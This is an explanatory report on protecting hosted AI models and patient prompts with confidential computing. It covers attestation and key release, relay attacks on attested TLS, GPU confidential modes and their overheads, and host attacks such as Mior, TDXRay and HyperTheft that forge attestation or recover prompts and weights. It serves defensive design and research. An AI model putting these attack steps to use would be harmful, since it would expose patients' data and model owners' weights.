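A confidential virtual machine protects whatever runs inside it, even a program that sends patient records to an attacker. Because the operator starts the machine, the hospital and the model owner need to check what the operator started before they send in any secrets. Attestation lets them do this remotely. The hardware signs a report of the software and settings the machine started with, and a key service releases the key to the model weights only if the report matches the expected values.

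### From encrypted weights to a running model

The steps below combine the design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of the chip maker's 2026 reference architecture. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.)

1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in a key service.
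2. The model owner builds a start-up image and gives the key service its reference values: the hash of the approved image, the acceptable firmware versions and the required settings.
3. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine from the image, and the hardware computes the hash, or measurement, of what it loads.
4. The new machine asks for the data key. A verifier, which checks reports for the key service, answers with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
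5. The machine generates a pair of keys, a public one for encrypting messages and a private one for decrypting them. The private key stays in its protected memory. The machine passes the public key and the nonce to the hardware, which signs a report covering both.
6. The verifier compares the report with the reference values.
7. If everything matches, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the machine's public key and sends it back.
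8. The machine recovers the data key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts accepting questions.

The signed report in step 5 has roughly this form:

report = Sign_K(measurement, firmware version, settings, H(nonce, public key))

K is the chip's signing key, which the chip maker certifies. H is a hash function that reduces the nonce and the public key to fit a small field, which the hardware signs without interpreting. The GPU supplies separate evidence, signed under its own certificate chain.

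| What the verifier checks | What the check rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the chip maker | A program that imitates the hardware |
| The nonce is the one it has just sent | A recording of an earlier report |
| The measurement is on the approved list | An altered image |
| The firmware is recent enough | A chip with known flaws that the operator hasn't repaired |
| Confidential mode is on and debugging is off | A machine that the host can look into |
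| The report covers the public key that came with it | An intruder who substitutes a public key to receive the data key |

All these messages pass through the host, which can delay or drop them but can't open the reply in step 7.

The procedure also protects the weights from the hospital's staff. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies an image with remote login disabled and no administrator command line. It also requires someone to register the image's hash before the key service releases any production key. If the hospital adds a login for its administrators, the hash changes and the weights stay encrypted.

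A thief can still copy the encrypted weights and keep them until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise logging every use of the key service. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

### Connecting the doctor to the right machine

The key service has now checked the machine, but the hospital's software hasn't. Ordinary encrypted web connections use TLS, a protocol in which the server proves that it holds the certificate for a name, such as the service's web address. The certificate doesn't show what software the server is running. The connection may also end before it reaches the confidential machine, because many services decrypt traffic at a gateway. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow for that arrangement, but it protects only the weights, since the operator can read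 the prompts at the gateway.

To keep the prompts private too, the hospital's software has to obtain and check a report itself. It can then encrypt each prompt with the public key in the report. Another method, RA-TLS, puts the report inside the server's certificate. *PRA-TLS* (2026) explains that the client can then check the report while setting up the connection, without a separate procedure.

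### The relay attack

The report and the connection can both be genuine but belong to different machines. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. An intruder could use the attack against the hospital if they had stolen the key for the service's certificate and could redirect the hospital's traffic.

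1. The hospital's software connects to the intruder's machine, which presents the real certificate.
2. The software sends a nonce. The intruder forwards it to the genuine server and gets back a genuine, fresh report.
3. The intruder passes the report to the hospital's software, which accepts it.
4. The doctor's question arrives at the intruder's machine in readable form. The intruder copies it, sends it to the genuine server and returns the real answer.

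The doctor receives a correct answer from the right model, so nobody has a reason to investigate. The nonce shows that the report is fresh, but not who is at the other end of the connection. What the intruder needs depends on what the report covers:

| What the report is tied to | What the intruder needs, besides control of the route |
|---|---|
| A nonce only | The certificate key, which may be stored on an ordinary gateway |
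| A certificate key generated inside the protected machine | That key, taken out of protected memory |
| The current connection | The certificate key, and a protected machine that the client accepts and the intruder can see into |

The report can be tied to the key exchange that TLS performs for each connection. The client picks a secret number *x* and sends g^x, and the server picks *y* and sends g^y. Both can compute the shared secret g^(xy), but an eavesdropper can't, because it is infeasible to work out *x* or *y* from what they send. An intruder in the middle doesn't know *y*, so it has to choose its own *z* and send g^z. If the report covers only the certificate key, an intruder who has that key can use it to sign g^z, and the client accepts the connection. The client refuses if the report covers g^y, because that value doesn't match the g^z it received.

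Gu and colleagues built a tool called TLSLatch on this principle. It holds back the client's outgoing data until the check succeeds, and the application needs no changes. On a server with a Hygon processor, it completed small requests in less than half the time taken by a design that runs one encrypted connection inside another.

Tying the report to a certificate key has proved weaker than many developers expected. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of binding a report to a TLS connection during the handshake, its opening exchange. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks, they found relay attacks on all seven. They recommend sending the report after the handshake and making it depend on a secret shared by the two ends of that connection.

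The first product with an official vulnerability record for this flaw was Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* states that Cocos AI's attestation reports were bound to a temporary key rather than to the connection, and that no patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026. In July, maintainers archived an implementation that the Confidential Computing Consortium had adopted, and a draft of a proposed internet standard was withdrawn by its writers. Sardar and colleagues say that Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service remain vulnerable.

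They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, citing its severity score of 7.5 out of 10, higher than those of several hardware attacks. The comparison is unreliable because some of the best-known physical attacks never received a score. In the Cocos case, the attacker must first extract a key from protected memory, through physical access or a side channel, and someone who can do that may be able to read prompts there anyway. The relay still increases the harm, because one stolen key lets the attacker read whole conversations on another machine for as long as clients accept the key.

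Even a report tied to the connection doesn't show whose building the machine is in. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, describes how an attacker with the signing key of any one genuine machine could redirect customers to that machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a second endorsement, in which a trusted organisation confirms that the machine is its own.

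### Who holds each role

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work further. In the hospital's case, the main roles and the ways to abuse them look like this:

| Role | What the holder controls | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The weights, the start-up image and the conditions for releasing the key | Build an image that secretly copies the hospital's prompts |
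| Cloud operator | The server, its storage and network, and starting the machine | Refuse to run the machine, or start an old image with a known flaw |
| Supplier of the confidential computing software | The program that requests reports and the tools that compute measurements | Hide a weakness in code that everyone has approved |
| Key-release authority | The reference values and the key service | Approve a malicious image, or give the key directly to a thief |
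| Hospital | The patient data, the list of users and the rules for keeping logs | Send input that exploits a flaw in the model server and exposes the weights |
| Application developer | The program between the doctors and the model | Log prompts before they reach the protected machine |

Whoever runs the key service has the most power over the weights. The cloud operator's own service is the most convenient choice, and some of these services can already check attestation reports. But the operator could bypass the release rules and decrypt the weights. A thief who took over the model owner's cloud administrator account could do the same by editing one policy. ANSSI adds that bringing your own key to the operator's service doesn't help, because you still have to trust the operator to use it properly.

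If the model owner runs the key service on its own machine, the operator can't change the rules. The model owner then has to write software that validates reports correctly, which is hard, and secure a link across the internet. This arrangement also reduces availability, since a failure at the cloud operator, at the key service or on the link between them can stop the whole system.

A third option is to run the key service inside a protected machine, so that the key never leaves that machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires this for models at its two highest security levels. Some protected machines have no permanent storage, however, so the key service may have to run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory.

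Reference values need the same care as keys. NVIDIA gives ownership of them to the key-release authority, but in its version for Kubernetes, the platform operator helps register them. The operator is one of the parties attestation is meant to check. If it can register a false value without review, it can get its own image approved. The authority should therefore compute the values independently or compare them with a published source.

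The key service also enforces only the model owner's policy. A model owner that wanted to read patient records could approve an image that leaked them, and the service would release the key as usual. The hospital therefore needs to check the image's measurement against its own approved list before it sends any records.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report proves that certain code started on a certain kind of chip with certain settings, but not that the code is safe. NVIDIA lists dangers that remain, including a malicious image from the model provider, flaws in the model server and an application that logs what users send. If the approved image writes every prompt to an unencrypted log, its measurement is still the same each time, so the verifier accepts it.

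The measurement may also cover less code than a customer assumes. Software can add memory pages after launch without changing the hash. To cover the rest, each stage has to check the next before running it: the firmware checks the kernel, the kernel checks the disk, and so on up to the model server. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud service for confidential virtual machines let customers audit this whole chain. The checks usually stopped once the kernel was running, before the model server started, so a dishonest administrator might replace the model server without affecting the attestation report.

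The start-up measurement also does not show what happens afterwards. If the agent's script runs in the same machine as the model server and exploits a kernel flaw to take control of the machine, a new report would still contain the same measurement, because the hardware hashed the image before the attack. This is another reason to run the agent's scripts outside that machine.

Old images create a similar problem. If developers find a flaw in version 1 of the image and release version 2, the hash of version 1 still matches genuine code that was once approved. An attacker who controls the host can start version 1, exploit the flaw and request the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". To prevent it, the key-release authority has to remove version 1 from its approved list. The hospital has to do the same with its own list, and both have to raise the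 minimum firmware version they accept when the chip maker fixes a flaw.

### Published builds and public logs

A measurement is a hash, so the hospital can't tell from it what the code does. If the model owner says the hash belongs to a program that keeps no logs, the hospital has to trust that claim. Publishing the source code helps only if the hospital can check that the source produces the same hash.

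A reproducible build makes that connection, because anyone who builds the image from the same source gets an identical file. The hospital or an auditor can repeat the build and compare hashes. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image, because a single embedded date would change the hash. Where this isn't possible, experts can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or an independent organisation can build the image.

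Someone still has to read the source, and a reproducible build doesn't catch a compromised compiler if everyone uses the same one. But NVIDIA says signed software and agreed measurements are often enough for companies to work together without reviewing each other's code, although code that handles customers' data may call for a source review or reproducible builds. Code that handles patient records clearly falls into that category.

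Even if a service publishes its source code, it could show one image to auditors and run another for a particular customer. A public log makes this harder. The service enters the measurement of every image it runs in a list that it can add to but not rewrite, and customers' software refuses any measurement that isn't on the list. An image made to spy on one hospital would then have to appear in the public log. The log doesn't stop a bad image from running, so it works only if people examine new entries.

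*Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025) builds such a record into DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Its design keeps the records in a ledger copied across several machines, with each copy inside an SGX enclave. The ledger therefore depends partly on the same kind of hardware protection as the services it lists.

### Detecting a substituted model

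If the hospital buys answers from a hosted service instead of renting a server, the service could charge for a large model and run a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited companies that resell access to well-known models and found that substitution was widespread. One service sold as GPT-5 had the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

Users can detect a crude swap like that from the answers, but they often can't detect subtler ones. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several detection methods on quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save money. Earlier work had found text classifiers about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, but they did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantized version. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge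 test at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. A statistical comparison of answers did no better than chance when the service used the quantized version for 20% of requests.

A dishonest service can also recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are the best evidence available from outside, but they vary somewhat between machines, and many services don't provide them.

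Sandboxes don't help here, because the service runs the sandbox and a distant customer gets no signed evidence of what is inside. Attestation can provide that evidence, but measuring the start-up image isn't enough, because in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design the image is a general-purpose loader that can run many models. The loader would also have to hash the weights and include the result in the attestation report, or refuse any weights whose hash doesn't match one built into the image. The hospital could then compare that hash with one the model owner publishes, without the owner having to reveal the weights. Quantizing the weights, or changing even one, would produce a different hash.

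Cai and colleagues point out that this needs open-source software, a reliable way to distribute the hashes and trust in the chip maker. The hospital has to know that the loader hashes the same weights it uses, doesn't quantize them after hashing and doesn't forward some questions to another machine. The report also has to be tied to every connection that carries a question. Otherwise the service could answer the checks from a server running the promised model and send the doctors' questions to a cheaper model.

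If the model owner is dishonest, it can publish the hash of a small model under the name of a large one. The hospital would then know only that the model stays the same. Ordinary benchmarks become more useful in that case, because a service running published, attested code can't secretly send the test questions to a better model.

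## Confidential computing on GPUs and its cost

A confidential virtual machine protects the hospital's model server, but most of the model's computation runs on a GPU, a separate device with its own firmware and memory. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read that memory and change the GPU's settings. NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced with Hopper chips such as the H100 and continued in Blackwell chips such as the B200, blocks that access and encrypts data passing between the GPU and the virtual machine. The mode also requires a CPU that can run confidential virtual machines.

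### How a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of the process. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the main steps. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University filled in many details by recording what NVIDIA's driver does on an H100.

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode. The setting takes effect only after a reset.
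2. Small security processors on the GPU check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it, so the operator can't install an altered version.
3. The GPU raises a firewall. The host can no longer reach most of the GPU's control registers, the settings through which software operates a device. It also loses access to a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory.
4. The driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, using the same kind of key exchange as TLS. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, for different parts of the GPU and different directions of travel.
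5. The virtual machine requests the GPU's attestation report and checks it.
6. If the report passes, the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready, and programs can run on it.
7. When the virtual machine shuts down, a reset wipes the GPU's memory and destroys the keys.

### The GPU's own attestation report

NVIDIA builds a unique secret into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its reports. Each report holds 64 records, each with a hash of part of the firmware or settings.

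The verifier traces the signature back to NVIDIA through a chain of five certificates. It uses its own copy of the last certificate, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one. It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and downloads the expected hashes for that driver and firmware from another NVIDIA service. The verifier must also confirm that the report came from the GPU attached to this machine, not from another genuine GPU.

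The service that holds the model key can require this report as well as the processor's. But NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware and publishes the values that the report is checked against. Most of the firmware is closed, so the hospital can't have it reviewed.

A GPU in developer mode would fail the attestation check, but a customer who skips the check may not notice the mode. Developer mode keeps the encryption on but lets programmers read performance counters, which are a side channel. In full confidential mode, the GPU accepts no work until someone marks it as ready. In developer mode, it is already marked as ready, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025).

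### Moving a patient record to the GPU

Data reaches the GPU through shared pages, just as it reaches disks and network cards. The driver encrypts a patient record in private memory and copies the ciphertext to a shared page. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it inside the GPU's protected memory. The model's answer returns the same way. Once the GPU's computing cores have used protected memory, the hardware blocks them from accessing anything outside it, so a faulty program can't write a record where the host could read it.

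This encryption does not repeat ciphertexts as the processor's memory encryption does, because the sender and receiver both keep a counter that changes with every message. The counter also makes the check fail if the host replays an old message.

The two sides must never use the same counter value twice with one key, so they need new keys from time to time. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list exceptions, including Blackwell GPUs and the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA warns that in the eight-GPU mode, an attacker could collect large amounts of ciphertext under one key and try to break it. Customers can get new keys by restarting the virtual machine.

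### Differences between Hopper and Blackwell

| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in a server | Up to eight |
| Traffic between the processor and the GPU | Encrypted, through shared pages | The same, with direct access to private memory to follow |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Memory inside the GPU package | Not encrypted | Apparently not encrypted |

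The NVLink difference matters for large models, which don't fit on one GPU. When eight Hopper GPUs share a model, they exchange intermediate results unencrypted, so anyone who taps the links or switches between them could read or alter the results. Blackwell protects this traffic, although software support for multiple GPUs came later. In August 2025, the software still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine.

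Blackwell's hardware supports direct access, but the processor, firmware and driver must support it too. The first parts of the necessary Linux code arrived in February 2026, and Gu and colleagues expected later versions to add more.

Published accounts disagree about the last row. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) says that the B100, a close relative of the B200, encrypts its high-bandwidth memory. Tinfoil (2026), a confidential computing company, says this memory stays unencrypted. NVIDIA's documents support Tinfoil's account. The release notes say that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic between the GPU and those chips, but the B200 entry makes no such claim. NVIDIA's white paper mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but it doesn't describe any encryption of the B200's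 memory, so it doesn't settle the question.

The B200 most likely relies on its packaging to protect its memory. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who opened the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA leaves such sophisticated physical attacks out of its threat model. For an attacker who controls only the host's software, the firewall is the barrier in either case.

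### Testing the firewall on an H100

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register space from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned a nonzero value, and most of the rest returned errors. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 fields (0.02%) returned nonzero values.

The firewall therefore hides nearly everything, but nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of the fields it leaves exposed mean. Some let operators manage the GPU, and at least one shows when the GPU has logged a memory error. An attacker might learn something about a workload from the others. The researchers only read the registers, so the scan doesn't show whether a host could cause harm by writing to them. They asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed fields do and why operators need them.

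### Six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU

The researchers also traced how data crosses the untrusted link and found six routes. NVIDIA had added encryption to an older system piece by piece, and some pieces still exposed information.

| Route | What the host can see or change | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Message headers and positions in the queue | Clues to the GPU's activity, and perhaps a way to repeat, reorder or skip commands |
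| Small memory transfers through that processor | How long each transfer takes | A rough idea of its size |
| Reports of memory errors | When a new report arrives | Very little, because errors are rare |
| Automatic movement of memory between processor and GPU | The queue used to set up the secure channels | A possible way to redirect the queue, though the GPU should reject unsigned commands |
| Wiping memory after use | The wipe commands and the signal that a wipe has finished | Knowledge of when wiping happens, and a way to forge the signal |
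| CUDA, the system that runs GPU programs | Unknown | Unknown |

Commands on the first route travel through a queue in shared memory. The driver encrypts their contents but not their headers. An attacker can easily find the queue by searching memory for a page that begins with its own address, because the table of the queue's addresses starts that way. Some headers show that a command takes up several slots, which is often enough to identify its type. The attacker can also change the markers that each side uses to find the next message to read.

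Across 4,394 transfers, those of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An attacker who watches the command queue could use this difference to tell large transfers from small ones. The researchers suggest making all transfers take equally long or adding random delays.

A forged wiping signal could be more serious, because it might make the driver treat memory as clean while that memory still holds patient data. The researchers did not demonstrate this. The fault may be hard to fix in software, because the security processor that wipes the memory can decrypt messages but can't encrypt its replies.

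None of these findings let the researchers read a prompt or copy a weight. However, prompts and weights travel over the CUDA route, and the researchers could not inspect its closed software. They saw the software fetch encryption keys and call standard encryption functions, but could only infer which data it encrypted. The hospital therefore has to trust NVIDIA's claim that the most valuable data is safe on this route.

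Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team before publishing, and their paper records no reply. They observed that newer drivers use separate keys for wiping memory, whereas older drivers reused another key. One of the new keys was not yet in use, and the researchers guess that NVIDIA may later use it to encrypt the wipe commands.

### Paired tests on Blackwell

Confidential mode would be of little use to the hospital if it doubled the cost of running the model. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance loss on a server with eight B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology, so they have an interest in low figures, but their method was careful. They ran each workload twice on the same machine with the same disks and GPUs, and changed only whether confidential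 computing was on. They restarted the machine between runs because a GPU left in a bad state had once made a 2% loss look like 16%.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Large model on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% less output |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% less output |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% less output |
| Small model on one GPU, stock software | 34% to 39% less output |
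| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10% to 13% more time |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

Asad and Grunseid put the overhead of confidential computing at 1% to 3% for well-configured inference (running a trained model). They give a figure of under 1% for one GPU with patched software, but in ten tests with different question and answer lengths, the median overhead was 1.2% and the highest was 6.5%.

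The difference between stock and patched software is large. In the worst stock test, output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second, so the hospital would need about 64% more GPU time for the same work. Nearly all the overhead came from communication. Confidential mode did not slow the GPU's own calculations or raise its power use, and it used only 0.7 GB of the B200's 183 GB of usable memory.

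### Why 181 small jobs add milliseconds

The CPU directs the GPU by sending it small jobs, such as a single matrix multiplication. Sending one took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, because each job has to pass through the encrypted command route.

Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model producing its next token for eight users at once. Each step needs about 181 jobs, so the expected delay is

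181 × 12 microseconds = 2,172 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds

The measured time per step rose by 3.7 milliseconds, from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. The calculation therefore accounts for about 60% of the increase, and the paper does not explain the other 1.5 milliseconds. It does describe 12 microseconds as a minimum, and the overhead per job was about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode.

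Sending fewer jobs reduces the delay. With a feature called CUDA graphs, the processor records the whole sequence once and then starts it with a single command. In the test program, this cut the confidential step to 2,589 microseconds, less than 4% above the ordinary time of 2,500. Real model servers can't always record the whole step. A popular one called vLLM still sent about 185 jobs per step. For that number of jobs, the predicted delay was 2.2 milliseconds and the measured delay was 2.28, a much closer match than in the test program.

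Stock software also loses time copying each new token back to the CPU. The model server normally does this while the GPU starts on the next token, but in confidential mode the copy holds up the server and leaves the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread fixes this, but the standard releases of the main model servers did not yet do this when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests.

### Costs that better software can't remove

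When several GPUs share a model, they combine their results many times for each token, and Blackwell encrypts this traffic. In one common operation, the data rate fell from 185 to 156 GB a second, a drop of 16%, although the paper lists it as 10%. Sending a small message from one GPU to another took about four times as long. Training involves a lot of this traffic, which is why confidential computing slows training more than inference.

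The loss therefore depends on how the hospital uses the model. Most of the slowdown occurs while the model reads the question, when the GPUs exchange large amounts of data, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. With questions of about 1,000 tokens, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 1% to 4% for answers of 2,048. The loss may also be large for an agent that reads long patient records and replies in a few sentences. In one set of tests with 256-token answers, it grew from 9% to 14.5% as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

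Those tests split the model's attention calculations across two GPUs. With a different model, set up so that each GPU did its own attention calculations, the loss instead fell from 11% to 2% as the input grew. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the loss. In the main test, four GPUs had half the confidential computing penalty of eight and produced 94% as much output.

Loading the model is much slower too. In one test, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 GB a second instead of 51.6, so 100 GB of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of two. The delay hardly matters if the model stays loaded all day, but it does if the hospital often switches models. GPUs in different servers also can no longer exchange data directly, which makes it harder to spread one model over several machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that effect.

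### How other measurements compare

Other tests mostly show larger slowdowns. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance on the newer B300, but its table shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, and only two of its 14 throughput results reach 98%. Yin and Wang (2026), who work for the confidential computing company Phala, found losses of 13% to 27% when serving language models on the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000. Like Asad and Grunseid, they attribute the slowdown to the link between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found that matrix multiplication on the B300 ran at 99.8% of its usual speed.

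Software probably explains more of the spread than the chips do. NVIDIA's test used the fixes for token copying and job submission, and its results were far closer to Asad and Grunseid's best results than to their stock ones. The hospital should therefore ask a provider for measurements of its own model, software and typical questions.

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran a language model with 7 billion weights on an H100 GPU rented from Microsoft Azure. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, and the loss shrank as they gave the GPU more work at once. The researchers do not sell GPUs, but Intel supported their work and supplied hardware.

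They also found that a small model may not need a GPU. The same model ran in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with less than 10% loss of output. With only a few requests at a time, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the processor. The costs evened out at about 128 requests at a time, or with longer inputs. The processor also encrypts its main memory, which the H100 doesn't do.

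These figures mostly leave out attestation. *OpenPcc* (2026) tested its open-source design for private model serving on an H100 with Intel's TDX. Attestation added only a few milliseconds per request when the system reused each result for a reasonable time, but reusing results means the client checks the machine less often.

### Confidential modes on other chips

Many AI chips have no confidential mode. NVIDIA's older A100 lacks one, as do some Blackwell products, including the small DGX Spark computer, according to NVIDIA in the developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. Chrapek and colleagues also reported in 2025 that the mode did not work with hardware partitions.

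NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, which would suit models too large for eight. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises speeds close to those of an unencrypted system, but Blackwell's results suggest that the slowdown will depend on how much the GPUs have to communicate.

VentureBeat presents AMD as an alternative supplier of this kind of protection. Researchers have also designed confidential modes for more specialised AI chips, whose makers can change the hardware more freely. A hospital considering any of these would need new tests of security and speed, because the H100 findings and the Blackwell overheads come from NVIDIA's hardware and drivers.

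## Attacks by the host on confidential workloads

The hospital's prompts pass through the server's main processor on their way to the GPU. Anyone who defeats the processor's protection can read them there, even if the GPU's protection works. Researchers have found many ways to do this. Some require only control of the host's software, which a dishonest administrator or a remote intruder could have, while others require a few minutes of physical access to the server.

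### False interrupts and false device replies

In 2024, the Heckler attack used false interrupts against guests under both SEV-SNP and TDX. The hypervisor sent an interrupt that Linux treated as an old form of system call, timed to arrive while a login program was checking a password. Linux put the result of that call where the program expected the result of the check, and the program let the attacker in. Linux developers have since changed how confidential guests handle that interrupt.

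A newer attack, Mior, targets the chip's security controller, the AMD Secure Processor, instead of the guest. Under SEV-SNP, this processor fills in the table of page owners while the server starts. A team at ETH Zurich found a way to interfere with that step, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and a device such as a graphics card.

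1. The attacker changes the routing inside the chip so that the Secure Processor's writes go to the graphics card's memory instead of main memory.
2. The Secure Processor apparently reads the values back to check them, and the card returns the right ones.
3. Start-up finishes without errors, but part of the real table is still uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.
4. The hypervisor can now rewrite the table's protections.

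The team used this to turn on debugging in a guest that had it disabled. The Secure Processor's debug commands then let them read and change the guest's memory. The method worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless one. An operator who did this could run an image that copies the hospital's prompts, and the model owner's key service would still release the key.

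*Mior* (2026), the researchers' summary, classifies this as a software-only attack. An AI server usually contains suitable devices already, so the attacker may not have to install anything. The attack falls within AMD's threat model, which treats the BIOS as untrusted. The team tested one Zen 5 chip, the EPYC 9135, and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may be vulnerable too. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers the rest of the update in December.

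Mior followed several similar attacks on AMD's start-up process. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) also redirected traffic inside the chip, and could read and write a guest's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that it had a 100% success rate. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the Secure Processor write values chosen by the attacker. All three attacks work because untrusted software can change the routes the Secure Processor uses to reach memory. AMD's fix for Fabricked did not address Mior, so the hospital should expect further attacks of this kind even on a fully updated machine.

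### Stepping through a guest and watching its memory

The host can track which memory pages a guest uses by blocking a page, noting when the guest tries to use it, and then unblocking it. On AMD's chips, a technique called SEV-Step also lets the host stop the guest after each instruction. The host can then list the pages in the order the guest uses them.

This list can reveal the data if the program looks in different places for different data. A language model's tokenizer does this when it splits a prompt into tokens, because it looks up pieces of text in a table, and "kidney" and "liver" lead it to different entries. *OTRO* (2026) describes how an attack called TDXRay used this to recover prompts from an unmodified guest under Intel's TDX.

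1. The attacker blocks and unblocks pages through TDX's ordinary memory-management functions. A cache side channel then narrows each access down to a 64-byte piece of memory.
2. The attacker sends the model some prompts of its own and notes which addresses the tokenizer uses for each piece of text. The resulting map stays valid until the program restarts.
3. When a real user sends a prompt, the attacker follows the addresses and works out the text.

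The reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals across several model families. A confidential GPU doesn't prevent this, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor. But the attacker must be able to send prompts to the same copy of the model server, which is easy on a public service and harder if the hospital accepts questions only from its own staff.

A firmware patch is unlikely to solve the problem, since both chip makers leave memory management to the host by design. The tokenizer would have to access memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on the prompt. *OTRO* explores one way to do this, oblivious memory, in which the program moves the table's entries around and makes extra reads so that the addresses reveal nothing useful.

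Some ways of saving memory create further leaks. Certain model servers load only the parts of a model that each token needs, so the parts they load depend on the text. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes how a host can extract tokens from such a server under TDX. The host can observe page accesses, when the guest requests new memory, which disk sectors it reads, and where in memory their contents go. The hospital could avoid most of these leaks by loading the whole model at the start and keeping it in memory, but it would need a larger machine.

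### Comparing ciphertexts

Memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext. A host that can read the ciphertext can therefore learn about the data by watching for changes, as Wilke showed in a dissertation on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP.

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of leak to steal neural networks running under AMD's SEV. A running network writes intermediate results to memory, and the pattern of repeated ciphertexts depends partly on the network's weights. The attack used a hypernetwork, a network that generates weights for other networks, to turn the leaked patterns into working weights. It did not require knowledge of the victim network's structure or valid inputs for it. The more than 8,000 sets of weights it produced scored between 77% and 97% on test data.

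These weights perform the same task as the originals but are not exact copies. Yuan and colleagues could still use the stolen network to extract training data and to plan damaging bit flips in the original. Generating the billions of weights in a language model would be a much larger task, and these results don't show that it is possible. Later research has also recovered a network's inputs from ciphertexts, which would concern the hospital more than the model owner.

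AMD's Zen 5 server chips have an optional feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory. TDX already returns a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext. On older AMD chips, programmers must change their software so that sensitive values don't produce recognisable ciphertexts, which is hard for a whole model server. Ciphertext hiding did not stop Mior, because the Secure Processor's debug commands return decrypted data.

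### Models only partly inside the protected area

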